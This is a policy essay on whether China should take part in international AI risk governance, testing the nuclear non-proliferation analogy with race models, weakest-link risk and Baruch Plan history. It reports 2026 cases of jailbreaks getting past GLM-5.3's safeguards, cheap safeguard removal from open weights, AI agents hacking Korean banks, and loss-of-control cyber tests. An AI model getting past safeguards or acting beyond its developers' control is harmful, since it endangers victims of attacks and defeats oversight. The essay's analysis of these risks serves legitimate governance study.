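# Should China be part of international AI risk governance? The argument from nuclear non-proliferation

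## The 2023 case for inviting China, and the nuclear bodies it refers to

International AI risk governance is the effort by governments to agree on rules, standards and checks for artificial intelligence (AI) that could cause serious harm. China is one of the world's leading developers of AI, and since 2023 politicians and researchers have argued over whether it should help make those rules. Supporters of including China often point to nuclear technology, for which rival states agreed on common rules. Tobias Ellwood, a Conservative member of the British Parliament, made that argument briefly on 8 June 2023.

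The 2023 case for inviting China came a day after the UK government announced, in *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, that it would host the first major international meeting on AI safety that autumn. The agenda included frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Devlin's *Invite China to your AI summit, senior Tory MPs tell Rishi Sunak* (2023) reported that Sunak, the prime minister, wanted "likeminded allies" to develop an international framework. Downing Street had also spoken of inviting only like-minded countries, which suggested that China would not be invited.

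Ellwood, a former defence minister who then chaired the House of Commons defence committee, told the Independent that China "absolutely" should come. He wanted "strict international rules" for AI research and use, as for nuclear power, with monitoring to keep the technology to "peaceful causes". Without "total buy-in from the start", he said, the danger would have space to develop, and borders would not contain it. He resigned as chair that September after a backlash over unrelated remarks about Afghanistan (McGrath, 2023, *Tobias Ellwood resigns as Commons Defence Committee chair*).

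### Ellwood's argument in steps

Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. Threats from AI cross borders.
2. Rules that miss a major developer leave the danger room to grow.
3. Membership must therefore be total, and it must be total early.
4. Nuclear power shows that strict international rules for a dangerous technology are possible.

Since China is a major developer, Britain should invite it.

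A remark to a newspaper will naturally have gaps, but these matter because so many later versions of the argument share them. Step 3 combines two claims, that every state should be a member and that states should join early. The first doesn't establish the second, because a set of rules can start with a few states and eventually include all of them, or start with most states and never get the rest. An invitation also doesn't guarantee "buy-in", since a government can attend a summit and sign nothing, or sign and not comply.

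Step 4 has to show more than its wording suggests. The existence of nuclear rules is enough to show that strict rules are possible, but it supports step 3 only if those rules worked because the important states joined at the outset. If the rules worked while important states stayed away, the same history counts against the need to include them "from the start".

Ben Garfinkel and Lennart Heim gave fuller reasons for acting quickly in *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, their report on a workshop at GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. Several participants thought that China would more readily adopt a framework it could regard as partly its own work. They also thought that Chinese AI policy had a "plasticity" that would soon fade as Beijing wrote its own regulations and took public positions. Other venues were unpromising because the OECD and the G7, two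 clubs of mostly rich democracies, would leave China out by default, and the United Nations might struggle to make progress.

These claims are about diplomacy and Chinese politics, and they don't depend on the nuclear comparison. They do depend on timing, because delaying the invitation would do less harm if Chinese policy stayed open to influence for longer than the participants expected. One participant opposed inviting China at all, arguing that its presence could make the summit less productive. Garfinkel and Heim accepted that other states might lose enthusiasm and that delegates might avoid some subjects with Chinese officials in the room.

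### Other reasons for the invitation

Several people wanted China at the summit for reasons that do not depend on Ellwood's argument. Alicia Kearns, who chaired the Commons foreign affairs committee, told the Independent for the same article that she wanted Britain to seek agreement on global standards. She also wanted it to understand China's AI capabilities and approach better, which would be useful even if China agreed to nothing.

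Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's former chief scientific adviser, thought it "never sensible to exclude the people who are leading" in a field, according to The National's *Rishi Sunak urged to invite China to global AI regulation summit* (2023). Huw Roberts, a doctoral student at Oxford, argued in a letter to the Financial Times that China had moved ahead of Britain and the United States in regulating AI and that its experience would help. Air Street Press, which opposed the invitation, summarised the letter to rebut it.

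Roberts's main argument is closer to Ellwood's. He was one of six contributors to Hüsch and colleagues' *Countdown to the AI Safety Summit*, a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI, where he used the example of AI systems that give people information useful for making biological weapons. If China has no part in the measures against this, he argued, people can get the same information from Chinese systems. This argument covers steps 1 and 2 and adds a mechanism. But because AI has uses across the whole economy, Roberts expected piecemeal agreements on particular harms, technologies and sectors rather than a single treaty or body. So someone can accept that frontier safety measures fail without China and still not expect a nuclear-style regime.

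Darren Jones, the Labour MP who chaired the business and trade committee, was even more doubtful about strict rules. In *UK summit is first step on long road to global AI safety*, Jones (2023) wrote that China ought to attend the summit, and that its attendance would push military AI off the agenda. He thought a global regulator with enforcement powers was unlikely. UKTN's *China should be at UK's AI summit, says Labour's Darren Jones* quoted him as saying that the Americans would not let such a regulator instruct their companies, especially while they feared that China would ignore it. He proposed instead a club of the most advanced AI nations, modelled on the G7, with China and the technology companies as members. This would include China early but leave out most countries.

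The commentator Alex Petropoulos made the plainest comparison with nuclear weapons in late October, in *Without China onside, Sunak’s global AI safety summit will be pointless*. He argued that people can copy a dangerous model across borders quickly and cheaply, so everyone's safety depends on "the least cautious developer worldwide". He credited the international community with limiting nuclear warheads to nine countries, and likened leaving China out to "disinviting the Soviets from the nuclear arms talks".

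Petropoulos also considered the obvious alternative of slowing China down. The United States was already using export controls, national rules that restrict sales of advanced chips and chip-making tools to certain countries. He estimated that developers use chips about 2.5 times as efficiently each year. At that rate, a training run that needs 1,000 chips today needs only 64 after three years, and the controls delay China less and less. The calculation is right if the rate holds, but it leaves out that the best-supplied developers enjoy the same gains and can use them to train still larger models.

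By then the government had changed its mind. The foreign secretary, James Cleverly, announced the invitation on 19 September, saying that Britain could not keep its public safe from AI risks while excluding one of the leading nations in the technology (Hughes, 2023, *China invited to Sunak’s AI summit despite Westminster spy row*). Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, defended the decision after the former prime minister Liz Truss had urged Sunak to reconsider it. He said in City A.M.'s *UK minister* that a world with one Chinese method of ensuring safety and another for everybody else "would not be safe". Unlike Ellwood, he distinguished between safety, which the summit would discuss, and advances in the technology itself, which Britain would share only with allies.

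Sunak's own justification was more modest than any of these. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, a week before the summit, Sunak (2023) said that "AI does not respect borders" and that a serious strategy meant "at least trying" to engage all the leading AI powers, a much weaker aim than total buy-in. He wanted an expert panel inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change rather than a nuclear body. The climate panel gives governments a shared assessment of climate science.

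### Three sets of nuclear rules

Ellwood spoke of nuclear power and Petropoulos of warheads. They could have been referring to at least three different sets of rules, which differ in who belongs, what members give up and whether anyone checks compliance.

The first concerns reactor safety. Its main treaty is the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which governments drew up after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chornobyl and adopted in 1994. It covers civil nuclear power plants on land. Each member reports on how it meets its obligations, normally every three years. The other members send written questions, and all discuss the reports at a review meeting. The IAEA's *The Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS)* describes this as an "incentive" convention with a "non-coercive" peer review, and lists 98 parties as of December 2025. The same accidents are a good argument for Ellwood's first step,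 and a 1986 convention provides for rapid warning when a radioactive release may cross a border. But the reactor rules came decades after the technology, and a government that does badly in a review faces little more than questions from other members.

The second set exists to stop civilian nuclear programmes from contributing to weapons programmes. Governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear energy and to check that nobody diverts it to weapons, a task the IAEA describes as reconciling "the dual nature of the atom". Its safeguards are accounting and inspection measures to detect diversion of nuclear material, and the prospect of early detection is meant to deter states from attempting it. The IAEA's *Safeguards explained* describes a yearly cycle in which the agency gathers information about a state and compares it with the state's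 declarations. The agency then designs an approach for that state, carries out checks on the ground and at headquarters, and draws a conclusion.

Safeguards apply as widely as they do mainly because of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. Non-proliferation means stopping more states or groups from acquiring a dangerous technology. The treaty requires every member without nuclear weapons to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. In return for forgoing the weapons, these members get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament from the members that have them. The treaty has 191 members, and more countries have ratified it than any other arms limitation agreement, according to *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA).

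The third, arms control, is a set of agreed limits on what those who already have a weapon may build, hold or do. Washington and Moscow negotiated such limits with each other. Liang and Kimball (2026), in *New START on the Brink*, credit a series of these agreements with dramatic cuts in both stockpiles since the end of the Cold War. The last agreement, New START, expired in February 2026, which left strategic nuclear weapons without a treaty cap for the first time since 1972, as the Federation of American Scientists noted in *The Aftermath*.

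Ellwood's wording could refer to more than one of these. "Nuclear power" suggests the reactor rules, but those are not very strict. The second set best fits what he seems to have wanted, because safeguards monitor for peaceful use and the NPT comes closest to universal membership.

Petropoulos conflated non-proliferation with arms control. Holding the number of nuclear powers to nine is non-proliferation, which keeps other countries from getting the weapon. The talks with the Soviets were arms control, between two governments that both had it. The distinction matters because inviting China could resemble either one. Under arms control, China would accept limits on its own frontier AI in exchange for American limits. Non-proliferation would require much less restraint from both countries, since they would act together to keep dangerous capabilities from everyone else.

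### What the comparison has to show

To argue from analogy is to conclude that because two things share some features, a further property of the first probably holds for the second too. The number of shared features matters less than whether those features produced the further property. Enriched uranium and advanced AI chips are both hard to make, for instance, but that helps the argument only if the difficulty of making uranium fuel was part of why inspectors could keep track of it. Anyone arguing as Ellwood did therefore has to pick a regime, explain why it worked, and find the same causes in AI.

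*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on the nuclear domain for lessons about AI. They fall into four areas: the early governance of a new technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and safety regulation at home. The reviewed authors are well aware of the differences between the two technologies. AI is software, private companies lead its development, it changes very fast, outsiders struggle to check what a developer is doing, and no event has produced a common fear of it as Hiroshima did for the bomb. Hatz's central finding is that the comparison is still useful, because several of its uses do not need the two technologies to be closely alike.

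Nuclear history has given writers on AI governance some of their vocabulary. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each power holds back from a bid for AI dominance because rivals could attack the infrastructure it depends on. The history also offers a warning about plans for AI that lock in one country's lead. Rivals will probably object to them much as the Soviet Union did to the Baruch Plan, an early American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which it rejected as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Nuclear precedents also widen the range of proposals that people will take seriously. Statesmen of the 1940s considered handing all dangerous nuclear activities to an international body, so a researcher today can suggest international control of compute, the processing power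 that trains and runs AI models, without seeming unreasonable.

Hatz makes a good case that critics who merely list differences have missed these uses. But this does not help Ellwood much, because he needed evidence that a particular treaty would work, and a useful term or a bold precedent does not provide it. Hatz also left out works that discuss the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case, so the 43 works included come disproportionately from people who found the comparison worth the effort. There is also only one nuclear age to learn from, and nobody can find out what would have happened if governments had chosen differently. Read generously, Ellwood was using nuclear power as a bold precedent, arguing that governments have done something like this before, so it is worth trying again. Step 4 is easy to defend in that form, but it does not support step 3.

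Some of the differences between nuclear technology and AI are smaller than critics suppose. Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, argues in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that states had to negotiate the line between peaceful and dangerous uses of nuclear technology, and that most proliferation crises were disputes about where it lay. This is a reply to the common objection that nuclear technology has a clear line of this kind and AI does not. Röhrlich adds that governments adopted the instruments they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones available. That is encouraging for the prospects of an agreement with China, but less encouraging for the prospects of a strict one.

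The nearest thing to a test comes from RAND, an American research organisation. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and asked what AI would have to be like for each model of governance to suit it. Elements of the nuclear model may fit if AI

- poses serious risks of broad harm;
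- has military as well as civilian uses, so that governments care about more than its commercial value;
- takes substantial resources to acquire and use;
- depends on physical assets that somebody can monitor and control.

Of the four older technologies, only nuclear technology has all of these features. Encryption lacked the last two. It was cheap to develop and consisted of knowledge and software, so American export controls failed to stop its spread.

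Vermeer found that AI, like nuclear technology, has both military and civilian uses and demands a great deal of technology and expertise. The comparison is weaker for physical assets, because the end products of AI development are digital. The most important are the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. Vermeer warns against any scheme that depends on controlling the distribution of these digital products. Specialised chips are easier to monitor, but this would no longer provide control if developers could one day build dangerous models on ordinary hardware. In that case, he would look to the example of genetic engineering, where researchers and trusted scientific bodies worked out shared guidelines.

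Vermeer adds a condition that he thinks may be the most important, which is that the parties must agree that certain dangers are worth avoiding. Such agreement could lead even competitors and adversaries to accept shared rules. In 2024 he judged that scenarios of AI catastrophe were still less detailed and rigorous than those for nuclear war, and he doubted that speculative risks could support a strong consensus. If the parties did agree, he could imagine an "IAEA for AI", an international body that sets safety standards and checks compliance, as the IAEA does. It would also have to assure other countries that they would receive AI's benefits, so that they had less reason to build frontier AI of their own. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a similar proposal from 2025, which would begin with immediate talks between the United States and China and have a first version of the agency in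 place by 2028.

Ellwood wanted everyone to accept strict rules at the outset, whereas Vermeer's last condition is that rivals must first fear the same thing. Sunak said in his October speech that there was not yet a shared understanding of the risks, and he hoped the summit would agree on a first international statement about them. Inviting China was a way to find out whether it would sign such a statement.

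## Why harm that crosses borders makes China's participation matter

Ellwood started from the claim that threats from AI cross borders. The argument for China's participation also requires Petropoulos's claim that everyone's safety depends on the least cautious developer. If he is right, AI is a weakest-link risk, meaning that the size of the risk depends mainly on the least careful actor, and one outsider can undo the care of the rest.

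The economist Jack Hirshleifer worked out the idea in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983). He imagined a low-lying island where each citizen builds a stretch of sea wall. A storm floods the whole island through the lowest stretch, so raising any other stretch achieves nothing. He contrasted this with a city defended by several anti-missile batteries, where one good shot at a single incoming missile saves everybody. Many other shared benefits depend on the sum of what people contribute.

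Scott Barrett sorted international problems in much the same way in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Eradicating smallpox was a weakest-link problem, because any country where the virus survived could reinfect the others. One capable state could deflect an asteroid. Slowing climate change depends on total emissions, and so mostly on the large emitters. Of these three, only smallpox required every state's participation. Ellwood's "total buy-in" is therefore necessary only if AI resembles smallpox, which depends on how harm from AI would spread across borders.

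### Four routes across a border

Harm can cross borders most simply when a developer publishes a dangerous model's weights. Anyone can then download, run and modify the model, and no government can recall the copies. In August 2026 the Beijing company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, launched GLM-5.3, a model with strong hacking abilities. Z.ai withheld the weights for two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners, then released them under a permissive licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

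Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against safeguarded versions of Claude. The study comes from Claude's developer, Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far.

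Better safeguards would not have helped much, because whoever holds the weights can remove them. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, put the cost of removing them at a few thousand dollars of compute. With published weights, then, the least careful of the capable developers sets the risk, because if one laboratory publishes a dangerous capability, everybody has it even if nine others have locked it up.

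Stolen weights would have the same effect, but the risk of theft depends on the developer with the worst security, which could be American. Chinese safety rules would not protect it. The House committees describe a cheaper way to get part of the same result. They accuse major Chinese developers of using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to distill American models, that is, to collect their outputs and use them to replicate the models' capabilities. If they are right, keeping weights private delays the spread of a capability for less time than an American company might hope.

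Of the ways AI can cause harm across borders, cyberattack has the most recent evidence. In the autumn of 2026, attackers broke into South Korean banks and other financial firms. Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, called this the first known case of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, hacking the financial sector. Park (2026) reported in *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* that by 14 October the attacks had reached 16 firms and exposed about 100,000 personal records.

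*Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) summarises the findings of the security company CrowdStrike, which thought the attacker was probably a Chinese speaker who wanted money. The attacker used ARTEX, a Chinese-made tool that probes networks for weaknesses, and ran it mainly on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

This is good evidence that the harm crosses borders, but weaker evidence that the least careful developer determines how much harm there is. The attacker also used GLM-5.3 and the American model Grok 4.6, in separate sessions of Anthropic's coding tool, so only some of the tools were Chinese. Police had not established the attacker's identity or location. The victims' carelessness mattered too. Regulators inspected 555 financial firms and found deficiencies, including missing security updates, at 130 of them.

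People also disagree about how much difference GLM-5.3 has made. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that Nathan Lambert thought the case for banning open models had weakened, because more than a month after the weights were released, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert made this point in his newsletter Interconnects on 6 October. CrowdStrike's report came out the next day and named GLM-5.3, though not as the attacker's main model.

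Defence against cyberattack can be more like Hirshleifer's missile batteries. Anthropic at first gave its model Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. One company's effort can protect users in every country, including China, as long as they install the fixes.

Chinese officials have the same worry about American AI. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in September that AI could make it easier to find security flaws and turn them into weapons. He cited Claude and OpenAI's GPT as examples, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

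Roberts's example in 2023 was help with making pathogens, for which the evidence is thinner. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, answered sensitive biological questions far more often than American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI measured whether the model complied and in how much detail, but not whether its answers were correct. The result therefore shows looser safeguards, but not whether anyone could use the answers to make a pathogen.

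If the help were real, this route would be the closest to smallpox, since one user of one permissive model could start an outbreak that reached every country. James Fearon, a contributor to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), thinks the main threat to national security from very advanced AI comes from individuals and small groups who acquire weapons of mass destruction or use AI to undermine whole societies. He worries less about war between great powers.

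The last route is loss of control, in which a system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot stop it. To do much damage abroad, it would need abilities that governments now test for. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a model from another Beijing company, Moonshot AI. The British and American institutes had the model attack a simulated corporate network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

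The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself if somebody directed it to and gave it initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders. More importantly, a model that attacks when told to is still under control, so the test measures what a runaway system could do but gives little evidence of how likely one is. The possible damage from losing control of a system grows with its abilities, so the most advanced developer may matter more here than the least careful one. A fairly careful American company at the frontier could pose a bigger risk than a careless Chinese one several months behind.

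### What leaving China out would cost

Only published weights and pathogens look much like weakest-link problems, and even they need a capable developer as well as a careless one. A simple formula can cover mixed cases. Suppose that each country i has some probability pᵢ of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and that these probabilities are independent. The chance that country i causes none is 1 − pᵢ. Multiplying these chances together gives the chance that no country causes one, so

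total risk = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ),

where ∏ means "multiply over all countries". When all the risks are small, the total is close to their sum, and every reduction helps in proportion to its size. When one country's risk dwarfs the others, the total is close to that country's risk alone, which is the weakest-link case.

The following numbers are invented to show how the formula behaves. Say the yearly risk is 2% from the United States, 2% from China and 0.5% from all other countries together. Strict rules cut each member's risk by 80%, and weak rules cut it by 40%.

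| Invented scenario | United States | China | All others | Total in a year | Total over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 2% | 2% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 37% |
| Strict rules, China outside | 0.4% | 2% | 0.1% | 2.5% | 22% |
| Strict rules, China inside | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 9% |
| Weak rules, China inside | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 24% |

In this example, the yearly risk without China is almost three times as high as it would be under the same rules with China included. Even if the members eliminated their own risk entirely, China's 2% would remain. But if bringing China in makes the rules half as effective for everyone, the world ends up slightly worse off than with strict rules and no China.

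The break-even point is a cut of about 44%. For small risks, a quick way to find it is to multiply the strict cut by the members' share of the original risk. Without China, the members account for 2.5 of the 4.5 percentage points, or 56%, and 80% of 56% is about 44%. In this example, then, it is worth weakening the cut from 80% to as low as 44% to bring China in, but no further. If China's own risk were 4%, the break-even cut would drop to about 31%, and an even weaker agreement would be worth having.

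George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that states keep most of the agreements they sign because many require little more than the states would have done anyway. They called an agreement deeper the more it changes what states would otherwise do, and argued that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement because they give members more reason to cheat. If a group has to settle on terms that its most reluctant member will accept, each reluctant state that joins tends to make the agreement shallower.

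The 40% and 80% in the example therefore have to be reductions from what each country would have done with no agreement. Z.ai tested GLM-5.3 for at least two weeks before releasing it, though no treaty required this. If a treaty had required two weeks of testing, Z.ai would have fully complied without changing anything about the release. China's signature on such a treaty would count as buy-in but would reduce the risk by very little.

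### How rivalry could raise the risk

The example also keeps China's risk at 2% whether or not China joins. Models of technology races suggest that rivalry could raise both China's risk and America's.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is the best-known model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. Every team most wants to win safely and regards disaster as the worst outcome. The model also includes a level of "enmity" between teams, from 0 to 1. At 0, a team values a rival's safe win as much as its own, and at 1, it considers a rival's safe win as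 bad as disaster.

When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity. If it were any more careful, the runner-up would do better to cut its own precautions and overtake. With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 1, the winning AI has a 10% chance of being safe. If enmity falls to 0.2, the chance rises to 50%. Armstrong and his co-authors found that additional teams can increase the danger, and that the danger is greater when skimping on safety matters more to winning than skill does. Their most surprising result was that the risk rises as the teams know more about one another's capabilities.

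This suggests that inviting China to talks would make both sides more careful if the talks reduced hostility. Talks that only told each side how close the other was could make them less careful, unless they also produced safety rules that both sides kept. The model doesn't include treaties or inspectors, though, and it assumes a single race with one winner.

Hatz explains that a later model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe combines the security dilemma of nuclear arms races, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make its rival feel less safe, with the uncertainty and advantage of being first found in patent races. In the model, closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. Investment in safety can also increase the risk, because states that feel safer may deploy immature systems sooner. So sharing safety techniques with China would not automatically make the world safer, even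 if China used them.

Both results depend on their assumptions, and experts disagree about which assumptions fit. Miles Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that rivalry already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security, with worse consequences as AI improves. Sarah Kreps thinks the greater danger is a long period in which states don't know what their rivals have, and that a faster and more transparent race could be more stable. She is concerned with governments that miscalculate, whereas Armstrong and his co-authors, who found that information is harmful, modelled developers in a hurry. An agreement that let the two countries see more of each other's AI could make governments less likely to miscalculate but developers more likely to rush.

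Companies' behavior in 2026 does not fit a simple race to the bottom. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that some American companies were slowing releases over security risks while Chinese ones pressed ahead with open-weight models tuned for cyber tasks. In a pure race, the American companies would have sped up. Z.ai's two-week delay was also a small step toward caution.

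### The distance between China and the United States

If closely matched rivals are the most dangerous, the size of the American lead matters. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of four to 14 months. CAISI found similar gaps in its 2026 tests. In the spring, it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, performed like an American model from the previous December, a gap of six months.

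The gap is narrower in cyber capabilities. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured leading open-weight models at four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Z.ai then released GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find vulnerabilities. According to Blanco, the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic published its analysis of GLM-5.3 only five months after announcing Mythos Preview. The House Homeland Security Committee concludes that the assumption of a safe six-month lag no longer holds in cybersecurity. Five months is not much less than six, and the committee was also arguing for American alternatives to Chinese models, but the trend in these tests is consistent with its conclusion.

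Other evidence from late 2026 is mixed. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index in July but had dropped to ninth by mid-September, after several new American models came out. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind. In October, however, the state newspaper China Daily had put the performance gap at around 3%, the smallest on record, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

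Gaps of 3% and nine months can both be right, because a difference in test scores depends heavily on the test. In CAISI's July results, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on a mathematics benchmark where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On a benchmark for building exploits, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and GPT-5.5 scored 41%. Months are more useful here because they indicate how long a precaution taken only in America would delay a capability's appearance elsewhere. Based on these measures together, that delay was between four and nine months in late 2026, and closer to four for cyberattack.

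### Every country, or only a few?

The number of countries that can build frontier AI depends on how strictly the frontier is defined. Every model at the very front of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has come from the United States, so only one country meets the strictest definition. If the definition allows a lag of under a year, China meets it too.

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while dozens of Chinese companies build competitive models. One of these, the food-delivery company Meituan, entered the field in June 2026 with a model it had trained entirely on Chinese chips. The number of companies strengthens the case for involving Beijing, because only the Chinese government has authority over them.

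It does not strengthen the case for involving every country. A country that can't build a dangerous model can't publish one either, so if the United States and China both kept such weights private, most of the risk from published weights would go away even if no other country signed an agreement. Other states would still need to protect their own networks and prosecute their own criminals, but they have reasons to do that without a treaty. In the invented example, all the other countries together account for a ninth of the risk. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, prefer a "cartel" of leading states and companies to a universal treaty. They want the cartel to enforce standards that make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI.

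Hatz notes that critics of the nuclear rules have long objected to a division between privileged states and the rest, and that a small club of advanced AI states could create the same division or deepen it. States left out would then have more reason to build frontier AI themselves or to welcome a supplier outside the club.

The number of states that matter is also likely to grow. The level at which a model becomes dangerous may stay fixed even as the frontier moves every few months. Before Kimi K3, only four publicly released models, all with private weights, had completed the simulated network attack that the British and American institutes use. As training gets cheaper, more countries will be able to reach any given level, even if none of them catches up with the leaders. A two-country agreement would therefore have to bring in other countries as they approached the dangerous level, which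 is a reason for the United States and China to start early.

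## How the nuclear rules were built and who joined when

Governments tried once, in 1946, to put nuclear technology under strict international control with every major power included from the start. The attempt began less than a year after Hiroshima and had failed by December. Today's rules came later, piece by piece. In most cases a few states agreed on something narrow and then persuaded others to join. Two of the five original nuclear powers, France and China, stayed outside the NPT until 1992.

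### The attempt at total control in 1946

In January 1946 the US secretary of state set up a committee under two officials, Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, to work out how the world might control atomic energy. Its consultants, led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, thought that inspection alone would not be enough. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) calls their March report the most detailed American proposal of the period. The report proposed a United Nations authority that would own all the raw material for bombs and carry out every activity with a military use. Countries could still run power plants, using fuel that the authority had treated so that nobody could make weapons from it. Experts at the time wrongly believed that such a treatment existed. The authority would spread its own plants across several countries, so that no single country would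 have them all if the scheme collapsed.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier acceptable to Congress, to present a plan to the UN, and Baruch changed the report's proposals. He left mining and refining to private companies and demanded swift punishment for violators, with no Security Council veto. His plan also began with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States would give up its bombs only at the end. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto, because the United States could learn what uranium the Soviet Union had and then abandon the process, having conceded very little. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, similarly complained that the Soviet Union's only two cards were American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress, and that Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

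The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied within days with a plan that reversed the order. All countries would destroy their atomic weapons within three months after the treaty took effect, and the Security Council veto would remain. Only the United States had atomic weapons at the time. In December, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which the others understood as a veto.

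Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan had more than enough reasons to fail. Any process in stages favours one side at each stage, and the two governments disagreed about how much each stage was worth. Inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown American bombers where to find Soviet factories. Neither government wanted an agreement very much. After August 1945, Stalin was committed to building a bomb. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years, partly because General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, believed the Soviet Union lacked good uranium. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

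The Baruch Plan is the closest precedent for Ellwood's "total buy-in from the start", and it is a discouraging one, because it failed even though the Soviet Union took part in the negotiations from the beginning. Baruch's terms were bad, but Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better policymaking would have saved international control. Among the changes that might have saved it, they list rough equality between the United States and the Soviet Union in both nuclear and conventional forces, which would have made a symmetrical bargain easier to find.

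They also warn against drawing too much from one case, especially one in which historians know far less about the Soviet side. Some of the differences they list between 1946 and the present favour an agreement on AI. Today's great powers know more about each other, and their interests conflict less sharply than those of the United States and the Soviet Union did. But they also list some of the obstacles noted by the writers Hatz reviewed, such as the leading role of private companies.

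### Narrower agreements, 1953 to 1963

With no controls in place, the number of nuclear weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. In his Atoms for Peace speech to the UN in December 1953, President Eisenhower suggested that the nuclear powers donate uranium to an international agency, which would distribute it for electricity, medicine and farming. His proposal did not limit nuclear weapons. The United States also began to share civilian nuclear technology directly with friendly countries.

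The Soviet Union at first wanted a ban on the use of nuclear weapons before it would discuss an agency. Its foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, also warned that civilian reactors would leave more countries with material for bombs. The United States and seven Western-aligned countries went ahead and drafted a statute for what became the IAEA. The Soviet Union, India, Brazil and Czechoslovakia joined the drafting in 1956. India, with Soviet support, argued for lighter inspection than the Americans wanted. About 80 countries approved the statute that October, and the agency was founded the following year. Until the NPT, most of the agency's checks covered particular reactors or shipments, usually because the supplier had insisted on the checks.

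The body that people now want to copy for AI began with a Western draft, and the main rival joined while the draft could still be changed. That precedent supports including China early, but it does not show that China must be at the first meeting.

Molotov's warning proved partly right. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. The reactor was not under international safeguards, and India had only promised to use it peacefully. Carl Robichaud writes in the magazine Asterisk that trade under Atoms for Peace sped up the spread of plants that could produce bomb fuel.

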